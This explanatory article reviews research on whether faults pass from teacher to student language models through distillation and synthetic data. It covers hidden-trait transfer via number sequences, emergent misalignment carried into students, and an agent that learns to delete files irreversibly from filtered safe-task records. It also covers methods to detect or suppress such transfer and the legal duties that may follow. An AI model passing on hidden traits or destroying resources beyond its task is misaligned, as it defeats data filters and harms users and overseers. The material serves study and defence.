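# Do safety obligations carry over when one AI model is trained on another's outputs?

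## How models are trained on other models' outputs, and what could carry over

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers once trained these models almost entirely on text written by people, such as web pages, books and code. They now also train them on text from other models. Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Synthetic data is the broader term for any training data that a model generated.

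A model trained on another model's outputs (the student) may pick up faults from that model (the teacher). These faults could include misalignment (a tendency to act against the aims of developers or users), backdoors (hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger), biases, or refusals to discuss certain subjects. Experiments can test whether such faults carry over, but whether legal duties that apply to the teacher also apply to the student is a question of law.

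### From human text to a teacher's text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 200,000. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The probability of a whole passage is then a product, which Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give in its general form:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

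During training, the computer checks, at each position in a passage, how much probability the model gave to the token that comes next. The penalty, or loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the loss slightly. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens (pretraining), then follow it with a shorter phase of worked examples and rewards (post-training). A base model is any model whose existing weights a developer uses as the starting point for further training.

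This procedure works the same way no matter who wrote the passage, so a developer can replace human text with a teacher model's text without changing the algorithm. Training a student model on the tokens a teacher generated is called hard-label distillation.

Soft-label distillation uses more of what the teacher computes. At each position, the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities for all possible next tokens, including the ones the teacher did not output. Suppose the text so far is "The soup is too" and only three tokens could come next.

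| Next token | Teacher's probability (q) | Student's probability (p) |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| salty | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| cold | 0.10 | 0.25 |

The usual measure of the gap between the two columns is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums over every token a in the vocabulary:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(a) · ln[q(a) / p(a)]

Here the divergence is 0.236 − 0.045 − 0.092 = 0.099, and it would be zero if the columns were identical. Training minimises a cross-entropy loss, which equals this divergence plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of how spread out the teacher's probabilities are (0.802 in the example). *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) points out that the student cannot change the teacher's entropy, so lowering the loss is equivalent to lowering the divergence.

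In the soup example, if the teacher wrote "hot", hard-label training raises the student's score for "hot" and lowers its scores for "salty" and "cold" by equal amounts, because the student had given those two equal probability. Soft-label training lowers the score for "cold" three times as much as the score for "salty", because the student overrates "cold" by 0.15 and "salty" by only 0.05. A single step therefore conveys that the teacher gives "salty" a higher probability than "cold". Hard labels would convey this too if the same sentence came up often enough, because the teacher would write "salty" one time in five and "cold" less often, but a passage of any length almost never recurs. A person who inspected the training text would see only the word "hot", not the probabilities the teacher gave the alternatives.

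Full soft-label matching requires the teacher's probabilities over a vocabulary that both models share. But hard-label distillation requires only text from the teacher, so a developer can do it with ordinary customer access.

Both methods have a weakness if the student is trained only on passages that the teacher wrote. In use, the student continues from its own words, so after an early mistake it is continuing a text the teacher would never have produced. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case bound from earlier work on imitation, in which a small error rate ε on the expert's examples can lead to a total error that grows as εT² over T steps. A text ten times as long can therefore have a hundred times the total error.

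On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the text and using the teacher's probabilities to correct it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the student receives the first 64 tokens of a document and writes a continuation. The teacher, whose weights stay fixed, computes its probabilities at every position, and the student is trained towards them. The loss is the KL divergence with the roles exchanged, KL(p ‖ q), which is 0.117 for the soup. Most of the penalty now comes from "cold", to which the student gives more probability than the teacher does, whereas in the first form most of it comes from "hot", to which the student gives less.

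In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only probabilities. This makes it harder to check for faults the student might inherit, because there are no teacher-written examples to search. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes using the method at very large scale, to merge more than ten specialist teachers into a single model of 550 billion parameters.

None of these methods copies the teacher completely. Song and Zheng report that a student can closely imitate a teacher's style and still lack its competence. They also report that, when the student's size and the amount of data are fixed, a stronger teacher helps only up to a point and can then produce a worse student. If useful abilities transfer this unevenly, a fault in the teacher is, on its own, weak evidence that the student has it.

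### Four ways to derive a model

A derived model is any model that a developer makes from another model, by changing that model's weights or by training on its outputs. Four ways of making one matter here, and they differ in who can notice a problem.

| Route | Who holds the weights | Who sees the training data | Who may not know the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model's weights | The original developer and whoever has a copy | The party that does the fine-tuning | Users and later developers, if the documentation omits the parent |
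| Distilling into the same base model | Usually one developer, for both teacher and student | That developer, in full | Outsiders who receive only the finished student |
| Distilling into a different base model | The student's developer holds the student; a closed teacher stays with its owner | The student's developer; the teacher's owner sees the answers its service sends out | The student's users; the teacher's owner may not know that its answers became training data |
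| Using bought or scraped synthetic data | The student's developer holds the student and often has no access to the teacher | The supplier knows how it made the data; the student's developer sees the result | Possibly the student's own developer |

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new examples. The model starts with its original weights, and whatever they contain stays unless the new training changes it. The practice is widespread. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, and traces large family trees of fine-tuned models. From parent to descendant, model cards (the documents that describe each model) get shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text, while licences shift from restrictive towards permissive terms. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports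 that 7 percent of model downloads on the site are of models at least two derivations removed from the original.

When teacher and student share a base model, the same organisation commonly runs both. In self-distillation, one example from Song and Zheng's survey, the teacher is a version of the model that sees a worked solution or some feedback, and the student learns to match its predictions without that help. The shared base deserves its own row because of experiments on subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait from data that has no visible connection with it. Tang and colleagues found this transfer far more reliable between copies of one model than between different models.

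The third route is to train a model on outputs from a different model family. To make Nemotron 3 Ultra a better agent, NVIDIA trained it on transcripts from models by OpenAI, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Alibaba and Z.ai. About 370,000 of the conversations came from a dataset in which DeepSeek-V3.2 carried out command-line tasks. NVIDIA's engineers clearly expected the model to pick up habits as well as skills. They found that agents in the raw transcripts of software repairs often completed the task in ways that "would teach undesirable behaviors". They built a filter to remove transcripts in which the agent used forbidden commands or got stuck in loops of editing and testing, but such a filter can miss behaviors its designers didn't think to look for.

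Developers can also carry a behaviour over deliberately. The same NVIDIA model was trained on about 135,000 safety examples in English and six other languages, with synthetic responses that followed a written policy. A more extreme case is SYNTH, a pretraining dataset made entirely of synthetic text generated from about 50,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that one model trained on SYNTH declined to answer questions on about 67 percent of subjects outside those articles, compared with 7 percent for a comparable model trained on the web.

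A developer that buys or scrapes training data may not know which models produced it. Arcee AI, an American company, had an outside firm, DatologyAI, prepare all the pretraining data for its Trinity models. DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code, much of it by rephrasing web pages. For the later phase of training, *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes the source of the synthetic instructions only as "stronger teacher models". The Chinese company DeepSeek says it did not deliberately use synthetic data to train DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model underneath its R1. However, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that some of the web pages the company collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base may have absorbed knowledge from them indirectly. The same could happen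 to any developer that trains on the current web.

Synthetic data is now common in training. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) write in *NeMo Data Designer* that rephrased and augmented web text usually contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens to pretraining. The most detailed account of where such data comes from is an audit by Adhikesaven, Sun and Min (2026), *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* They built an AI system that reads papers, model cards and code, and applied it to four unusually well-documented models. For the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, it found 89 links to other models that had affected the training, counting links further up the chain. For NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, it found 273. Across all four models, it found 350 links in which something upstream had generated, filtered or otherwise processed training data, and only 28 in which one model's weights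 descended from another's. A search for inherited faults that looked only at weights would therefore miss most of these links.

The chains had up to eight steps, and developers did not know about some of the chains behind their own models. The main paper on DR Tulu, a research assistant, attributes the model's training data to OpenAI models. An appendix mentions examples from a tool called ScholarQA, and ScholarQA's code calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 by default. The auditors could trace only what developers had published, so their counts are minimums. Outsiders could not trace such chains at all for closed models.

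### Whether a property reappears, and whether a duty applies

Even when a model is known to have been trained on another's outputs, showing that it inherited a fault requires a comparison, because a student might have got the same bias from its own base model or from the web. Tang and colleagues, for instance, train a second student in the same way on data from a teacher without the trait, and count only the difference between the two students as transfer. Determining whether a duty applies requires reading statutes, licences and contracts, and the answer depends heavily on the type of duty.

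A duty based on origin applies to a thing because of what it came from. When a food authority recalls every product made from a contaminated batch of flour, a biscuit from that batch must go back even if it is harmless, so an inspector only needs to check the batch number. A duty based on the model itself works like a speed limit, which applies to a car because of how fast it is going, regardless of who built it. For AI models, the relevant property may be size, ability, behaviour or use. A rule that applies above a certain amount of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in the training) is of this kind.

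A duty based on a model's origin works only as well as the records of that origin, and the DR Tulu case shows how easily those records fail, even among developers who publish nearly everything. A duty based on the model itself doesn't need those records, but it catches an inherited fault only if the fault affects what the rule measures, so it misses a backdoor that stays inactive during testing. A student model can therefore inherit its teacher's fault without any duty covering it, or fall under a duty because of its teacher without having inherited anything harmful.

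Licences already produce the second situation. Meta's licence for its Llama 3 models prohibits using their "output or results" to improve any other large language model. Hugging Face trained its small model SmolLM3 partly on mathematical web pages selected by a filter that had learned from Llama's ratings of how educational various pages were. Such data need not contain any text written by Llama. Adhikesaven and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prohibition covers ratings used this indirectly. The Allen Institute was more cautious with Olmo 3. It rebuilt one mathematical dataset using Alibaba's Qwen3 instead of Llama, and from another collection it kept only reasoning examples that had involved no Llama model. The auditors describe the switch to Qwen3 as a move to a more permissive teacher. That reason concerns Llama's licence and would hold even if Llama's output were faultless.

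## A preference passed on through filtered number sequences

A student model can inherit its teacher's faults even after a developer reads the training text and removes whatever looks wrong. In 2025 Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues described an experiment that showed this, and *Nature* published it in 2026 as *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits Through Hidden Signals in Data*. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it write only numbers. A student trained on the numbers came to prefer owls too. This was the first demonstration of subliminal learning.

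The teacher and the student start as copies of the same base model. The teacher gets a system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. It then receives thousands of requests to add up to ten numbers to a list of random numbers, such as 689, 494, 489. A filter keeps only answers that consist of whole numbers from 0 to 999 with a consistent separator. The researchers fine-tune the student on about 10,000 of these answers, without the owl prompt, and then ask it about 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" A control student trains on numbers from a teacher without the owl prompt.

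Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, repeated the experiment with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. The model chose the owl in 1.1 percent of its answers before training and in 30.7 percent afterwards. Results varied widely between runs (the standard deviation was 15.7 points) and between animals. The share of answers choosing the whale rose from 0.6 to 48.1 percent, while the share choosing the cat rose only from 1.7 to 6.5 percent. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, the owl preference transferred on average, but the cat, dog, tiger and whale preferences barely changed.

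The student may be learning to bring owls up rather than to prefer them. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies of this kind cannot separate the two, because they use teachers that favour the animal. Tang and colleagues checked part of this in small models, using prompts on unrelated subjects such as arithmetic and capital cities. The probability of the teacher's animal rose by 0.29 to 0.47 on prompts about favourite animals and by only 0.018 on the unrelated ones. Their students had therefore not learned to say "dog" everywhere, but the check could not rule out that they mentioned dogs whenever animals came up. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students also picked up traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait, so an evaluator who asks only about the original trait could miss them.

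Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher produced computer code or written-out reasoning instead of numbers, and when the trait was misalignment instead of a preference for owls. They did not find it when the teacher and student came from independently trained base models.

### The shared-start argument

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why a common base model matters. A simplified version takes a few lines of algebra.

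Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model, and f(θ) the scores that a model with weights θ gives to possible next tokens on the training prompts. The teacher is the base model shifted by a small change D, so its weights are θ₀ + D. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each score changes when each weight rises slightly. For a small D, the teacher's scores are approximately

f(θ₀ + D) ≈ f(θ₀) + JD

The student starts at θ₀, so the gap between its scores and the teacher's is JD. If the loss is half the squared gap, one step of gradient descent with step size η changes the student's weights by

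Δ = η · J'JD

where J' is J with its rows and columns exchanged. Multiplying this by D shows whether the student moved in the teacher's direction:

D · Δ = η · D'J'JD = η · ‖JD‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the prompts were about. With the cross-entropy loss that language models use, an extra matrix appears between J' and J, but it cannot make the product negative either. If the student is trained only on the tokens that the teacher wrote, the result holds only on average over everything the teacher might have written, and a single sequence can move the student away from the teacher.

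The argument assumes that the student starts from exactly the teacher's original weights, that D and the step are small enough for the linear approximation, and that training uses plain gradient descent. It also assumes that the teacher's weights have been changed. In the usual owl experiment only the teacher's prompt differs, so D is zero and the argument does not strictly apply. It applies to Cloud and colleagues' variant with a fine-tuned teacher, and it would extend to a prompted teacher if some small change of weights had nearly the same effect as the prompt.

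Even where the assumptions hold, the student may not acquire the particular trait. Consider a toy model with two weights, whose score on number prompts rises by 2 for each unit of the first weight and by 1 for each unit of the second. If the teacher's change is D = (0.1, −0.05), then JD is 0.15 and the student moves in the direction J'JD = (0.30, 0.15). The product of J'JD and D is positive (0.0225), so the student gets closer to the teacher. But the student's second weight has risen, while the teacher's fell. If the owl preference grows when the second weight falls, the student's preference is now weaker than it was at the start. Such a reversal may be less likely with real models and thousands of varied prompts, but the inequality does not rule it out. It also does not determine how far the student moves or what happens over thousands of steps.

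The theorem gives no prediction for a student that starts from different weights than the teacher. The gap between that student's scores and the teacher's reflects every difference between the two models, and most of those differences have nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between different models, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary, but the theorem shows only that they help.

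### Transfer between different models

In October 2026 Tang and colleagues tested which aspects of being "the same model" matter. They used Pythia and OLMo, two openly documented model families with versions that differ in random starting weights, the order of training data or the training corpus itself. The main Pythia models have 160 million weights and the OLMo models about a billion, both very small by current standards. These models continue text instead of answering questions, so the team measured the probability of an animal's name after phrases such as "My favorite animal is the".

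The team first checked the models and found that three released versions of Pythia, which supposedly had different starting weights, had the same ones as the original, so the researchers trained replacements. They then fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, filtered the numbers the teachers generated, and trained thousands of students on them under many settings. Each student had a matched control trained on numbers from the teacher's base model before fine-tuning. To find transfer that an average might hide, the team counted the students whose preference was stronger than every control's.

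| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
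| OLMo, different starting weights and corpus | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Between Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer occurred in every condition, so none of the shared properties is necessary. In the Pythia condition where both properties differed, 5,010 students beat every control; by chance, more than 586 would do so only one time in twenty. But the medians exclude the students that didn't beat the controls, about four in five in that condition, so they overstate the typical effect. The untuned small models gave these animals probabilities between 0.1 and 1.2 percent, so a gain of 0.8 percentage points is large in relative terms, though few users would notice it. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models tended to follow long training that damaged the student's general language ability.

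Two models trained with the same recipe can still differ enough to weaken transfer between them. The team retrained Pythia-160M with the original initial weights, data order and software version, but on different hardware. Transfer between this copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained with different data orders. A developer's records would therefore have to identify the exact weights that teacher and student started from, not just the name of an architecture or a dataset.

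A model can also be good at transmitting a preference but poor at acquiring one. Tang and colleagues saved Pythia at many points in its pretraining and paired every saved version with every other as teacher and student. Multiplying one number for the teacher by one for the student, with a correction for versions close together in training, reproduced 95 to 98 percent of the variation in transfer. So a developer who distils a teacher into a copy of itself and finds little transfer has not shown that the teacher is safe for other students.

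The advantage of a shared base model largely disappeared in on-policy distillation, where the teacher supplies only probabilities. The researchers gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on thousands of synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how popular bears are, and they removed animal words from the students' training text. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs in which the teacher and student had different base models. In 13 of the 30, the teacher transmitted more of the preference than a teacher made from the student's own base model.

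Part of the reason is that the teacher's probabilities can give weight to the animal's name even when the name does not appear in the text. When the team limited the comparison to the teacher's ten most likely tokens and removed 43 animal names from it, transfer within one model fell sharply but did not vanish, while transfer from Pythia-160M to the larger Pythia-410M almost disappeared. Much of the signal between different models could therefore be found by inspecting the teacher's probabilities, but only if someone had kept them.

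### What the numbers contain

A teacher that prefers dogs might write some numbers more often than its base model does. To test this, Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in 10,000 answers by a biased teacher. They took answers from the untuned base model and replaced every number with one drawn at random in proportion to those counts. The new sequences kept the teacher's number frequencies but lost any connection between one number and the next, or between the answer and the prompt.

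For the dog preference in Pythia-160M, students trained on the teacher's real sequences gave "dog" a probability of 0.730, those trained on the random draws 0.459 and the controls 0.011. The share of the transfer that survived was

(0.459 − 0.011) / (0.730 − 0.011) = 62%

Across four animals and three versions of Pythia, between 40 and 92 percent survived. The particular numbers mattered. When the team kept the distribution's shape but assigned its probabilities to different numbers of the same length, transfer fell to near the control level in five of six comparisons.

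The artificial answers gave the student more chances to learn the frequencies, because they contained about ten numbers each, while the teachers in this test usually wrote one. When the researchers cut the artificial answers to a single number, the share for the dog preference fell from 62 to 29 percent.

In the OLMo models, the ten-number version preserved only 5 to 36 percent. Cloud and colleagues had earlier found that transfer in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano dropped sharply when they shuffled a teacher's numbers across all its answers, and Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues found the same in Qwen and Google's Gemma. Transfer in larger chat models seems to depend more on which number follows which in a given context. Such a pattern, spread over thousands of contexts, is much harder to find by inspection than a difference in number frequencies, which anyone with access to the base model can check.

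### Explanations and where they conflict

Zur and colleagues proposed that some number tokens and animal tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of a certain number also raises the probability of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues then found that transfer persists when training uses only numbers without such links. They traced the transfer to divergence tokens, the rare positions at which teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. Leaving those positions out of the loss removes most of the transfer.

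Divergence tokens concern where the signal is in the data, while *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside the student. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in some direction when added to its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing text). The researchers computed one vector from the average difference the trait prompt makes to the teacher's activations, and another from the average difference training makes to the student's. The two vectors were closely aligned.

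They then intervened on both vectors. When they removed the first from the teacher's activations while it wrote numbers, with the trait prompt still in place, its students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the change along the second in a trained student, over half of the preference disappeared. The rest must come from something a single vector at one layer does not capture. The account does explain why preferences for some animals fail to transfer. Of 16 animals tested in Qwen2.5-7B, four (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that could not make the untrained model prefer them, and none of those four preferences transferred. The account may also fill the gap in the shared-start argument, since adding a constant to the activations works much like a small change in the weights.

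Tang and colleagues found steering less useful as a predictor. Across 102 teachers that preferred dogs, the strength of a teacher's steering vector had a correlation of 0.80 with transfer, slightly lower than the 0.86 for the teacher's stated preference. Once they accounted for that preference, steering explained only 0.3 percentage points more of the variation in transfer. This conflicts less with the findings of Blank and colleagues than it seems to, because Blank and colleagues compared different animals within one model, while Tang and colleagues compared different teachers for one animal.

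Findings conflict on whether subliminal learning depends on the training method. Most of these experiments use low-rank adapters (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with such adapters, and Nief, Fu and colleagues titled their paper *Subliminal Learning Is a LoRA Artifact*. Blank and colleagues also concluded that transfer needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, which adjusts each weight's step size separately.

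Tang and colleagues found counterexamples to both claims in Pythia-160M. Plain gradient descent transferred the preference at least as well as Adam after they raised the learning rate several hundredfold. When they trained all the weights, plain gradient descent still transferred the preference, though more weakly, but Adam failed to at any of eight learning rates. They cite Lawrence Feng's finding that training all the weights does transfer a preference if the student gets far more than 10,000 examples. Commercial distillation often uses far more, so the failures at 10,000 are only limited evidence that it won't transfer preferences.

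Transfer can occur between different models, but there is little of it when larger chat models write the numbers. Liu and colleagues had Qwen, Llama and Gemma each generate 40,000 number sequences, then trained each student on the quarter that the student scored as most typical of the biased teacher. Qwen students chose owls in 10.4 percent of answers after training on Qwen's numbers, 1.0 percent after Llama's and 2.1 percent after Gemma's. With a malicious teacher, the corresponding rates of misaligned answers were 45.2, 0.4 and 0.0 percent.

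The same group scored each sequence by how much more likely the biased prompt made it. An example's score correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with its immediate effect on the student. When they sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps, the score's correlation with the student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Transfer builds up from many small effects, so a filter that looks for individual bad examples has little to detect.

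### Misaligned teachers

A love of owls is harmless, so the practical importance of these results depends on whether harmful traits are passed on in the same way. Later experiments have tested the habits of agents, among other things. For misalignment, the most detailed comparison of training methods is in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, first released in May 2026).

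Fine-tuning on 4,100 harmful answers of one narrow kind, such as bad medical advice, made the teachers misaligned. Such training often makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects too, an effect known as emergent misalignment. The students began as copies of the model the teachers were fine-tuned from. For two of the three methods, each teacher answered 240 harmless questions several times, and another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, removed any answer that looked misaligned or incoherent. One of these methods trained the student on the remaining text, and the other also trained it to match the teacher's full probabilities on that text.

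In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers to the same questions, and the teacher supplied only its probability for each token the student had chosen. This gave the student less information about the teacher than Tang and colleagues' version, which compared the two models over the whole vocabulary. The table gives the percentage of answers that were coherent but misaligned, averaged over several subjects and kinds of request.

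| Model | Teacher | Student trained on the teacher's text | Student matching full probabilities | Student trained on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.1 | 29.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 46.5 | 26.3 | 36.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 49.8 | 27.1 | 39.7 | 38.9 |

On-policy students came out more misaligned than students trained on the teacher's text, even though they never saw anything the teacher wrote. This could be because the student occasionally produces a harmful answer by chance and the teacher rewards it. To test this, the researchers removed misaligned answers from the student's outputs before each update. They discarded 15 to 20 percent of the samples, but the final misalignment was the same.

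The subject of the training questions strongly affected how often students gave misaligned answers. In a separate comparison using Llama, on-policy students gave misaligned answers 67.2 percent of the time after training on the general questions and 24.5 percent after training on mathematics problems, although the mathematics set was more than six times as large. The original model's rate was 6.7 percent, so restricting a bad teacher to mathematics reduced the harm but didn't prevent it. The teacher determined which kinds of request the misalignment affected most. Students of a teacher trained on bad medical tutoring showed that teacher's pattern of misbehavior even when another model had written the text.

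Misalignment does not always pass through numbers so easily. Liu and colleagues' malicious teacher raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 29.5 percent in Qwen, but the share stayed at 0.6 percent in Llama. Askin and colleagues used ordinary questions and answers, so their experiment is closer to how developers distil models. Such text also leaves more room for a teacher's attitudes to affect the wording, even after filtering.

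A teacher model can pass on a trait even without supplying text or token probabilities. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student writes all the text, and a judge model with a hidden trait gives each answer a single score. The student still picks up the trait, but not when the researchers remove the differences between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the trait. Developers who use one model to grade another would not usually think of the grader as a teacher.

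### Attempts to suppress and detect transfer

A developer that knows which trait it wants to keep out can monitor for it during training. Liu and colleagues use a fixed set of test questions to measure how far the student has moved in the direction of the trait, and add a penalty to the loss whenever the movement leaves a permitted range. In Qwen, this cut misaligned answers from 29.5 to 6.4 percent and owl answers from 30.7 to 1.7 percent. Qwen's accuracy on the number task fell by at most 0.14 points in the animal runs and did not change in the malicious run, while Llama's fell by about 4 points in the animal runs. The method does not protect against traits the developer does not measure.

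A more general approach penalises the student for departing from its base model in any way. Liu and colleagues tried this on the malicious teacher and found that matching their own method this way lowered accuracy by about 12 points. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that this trade-off depends on when the penalty is applied. Their "liminal training" adds the KL divergence between the base model and the student to the loss, at full weight for the first of three passes through the data, then steadily reduces the weight to zero.

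The tests covered five models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and averaged the probability of the teacher's animal over all of training. When students trained on number sequences, the method reduced the average gain in that probability from 3.0 to 0.2 points. When they trained on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, it reduced the gain from 3.32 to 0.85 points, and the students still learned most of the mathematics. Their accuracy rose by an average of 22.2 points, compared with 23.0 under ordinary training, but that average includes a loss of 7.3 points for Llama. The method also needs an extra pass through the model at every step. Rewording the prompts and freezing some of the model's layers both worked less consistently.

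Timing had the clearest effect on a trait that was visible in the training data. The researchers trained a small Qwen model on mathematics solutions that GPT-4.1 nano had written in French. The student then answered English questions in French 74.6 percent of the time, averaged over training. Liminal training kept this rate at its original 5.5 percent, though final mathematics accuracy was 51.8 percent instead of 59.1. Applying the penalty only in the last pass left the rate at 39.1 percent. The researchers also tried to test misalignment but could not reliably make it transfer in these models, so it is unknown whether the method would stop it.

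In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) present STIFLE, a method for finding and removing a hidden trait that nobody has named. They write that all existing defences require knowledge of the trait. Liminal training is an exception they overlook, but STIFLE also identifies what it removes. A teacher generates datasets for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each. A hidden trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes from learning to code or summarise should vary. STIFLE therefore favours directions in which the changes have a high average and a low variance.

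Suppose three datasets move the student by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the trait's direction and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The skill has the larger average, 6 against 1, but dividing each average by the variance of its three values gives 150 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the trait stands out. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers computed the direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from a student trained on a tenth task. This removed the animal preference with almost no loss of performance. When they instead pushed a student far enough along the same direction, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which lets a developer identify the trait.

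The method requires varied datasets from one teacher and a training run for each. Egan and colleagues tested it on one model with small adapters, and only for animal preferences. They used the same teacher prompt for every task, which makes the trait unusually consistent. A backdoor that appears only after a trigger might not be consistent enough to find, and they leave that case to future work.

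Researchers can also examine a dataset without training a student on it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove that, under idealised conditions, no system prompt predicts a prompted teacher's data better than the one that produced it. Their method, SALVE, searches for that prompt. It first adjusts 128 artificial tokens until they help the base model predict the numbers. It then asks the model to put those tokens into words and keeps the sentences that predict the numbers best. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven standard prompt-search methods never did, although an earlier method that also asks the model to put such tokens into words did so in 17.

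SALVE identified the animal even in data that had almost no effect on Llama students. Those students began to acquire the preference when Hu and colleagues changed the training, either by adding 16 arbitrary tokens to the system prompt or by training only the weights that represent individual tokens. A developer could therefore train one student on a dataset, find no effect, and pass the data on to someone whose training method transmits the trait.

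The method can also produce false details. From data that the researchers had selected to encourage flattery, it recovered one prompt that included a remark about being judgmental about carbs. The method returns a single description, so it may find only the most prominent trait in a dataset that carries several. Like the other three methods, it has been tested only on stored text or preference data, not on the on-policy training in which Askin and colleagues found that misalignment transferred strongly.

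## An agent's habit of deleting files passed on through safe tasks

The experiments with owls and bad advice measured what a student wrote. Developers also distil agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a file system or a command line. An agent with an inherited fault can destroy something before anyone reads its output. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether a student trained on records of safe tasks can learn to delete files. They released the study in April and revised it in November with more test tasks.

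### From the teacher to the student

The researchers first trained a teacher agent to favour deletion, so it tended to delete something when a task left it a choice. It worked through an API-style interface, picking from a fixed set of named operations instead of writing its own commands.

The researchers then gave the teacher tasks that seemed safe and recorded its trajectories, meaning the steps it took, in order, including which tools it chose. They used a keyword filter to remove every explicit mention of deletion, then fine-tuned the student on what remained.

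Finally, they gave the student 100 ambiguous tasks, which an agent could complete with or without destroying anything. A request to tidy a crowded folder would be ambiguous, because an agent could delete the old files or move them to an archive. Over 1,500 trials, the student's first action was destructive 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the baseline.

The researchers also tested whether such choices lead to damage by letting the student work over several turns in an environment where its tool calls took effect. The student irreversibly destroyed a resource in 33.9 percent of these episodes, compared with 6.4 percent for the baseline. The baseline's rate is probably higher here because an agent with several turns has more chances to delete something.

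The effect was much smaller on TerminalBench, a public set of command-line tasks, at 7.7 percent compared with zero. This may be because benchmark tasks usually specify the required result, so an agent has fewer chances to follow a habit.

In a second experiment, the agents wrote shell commands freely instead of choosing from a fixed set of operations. The teacher preferred chmod, a command that changes who may read, write or run a file, when chown or setfacl would have done the same job. Choosing chmod is not dangerous in itself, but the experiment tested whether a preference for one action survives when the student can write any command. The preference did survive. When the transfer was strongest, students used chmod as their first permission-related command in 30 to 55 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 10 percent for the baselines.

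### Controls, sizes and model families

Training on any agent's records might make a student more likely to delete files, even if the teacher has no habit of deleting them. A student that has learned to answer every request with a tool call will sometimes call the deletion tool when, before training, it might have asked a question or declined. The experiment therefore needs a control student trained the same way, on records in the same format, from a teacher without the habit. If the control's deletion rate also rises, that much of the increase comes from training on agent records in general, not from the teacher's habit.

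The April version of the study included such a control and several pairs of models. The number after each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Teacher | Student | Rise in deletion rate (percentage points) | chmod first, baseline | chmod first, student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 95 | 5% | 30% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 95 | 10% | 55% |
| Llama 8B | Qwen 7B | 80 | 0% | 45% |
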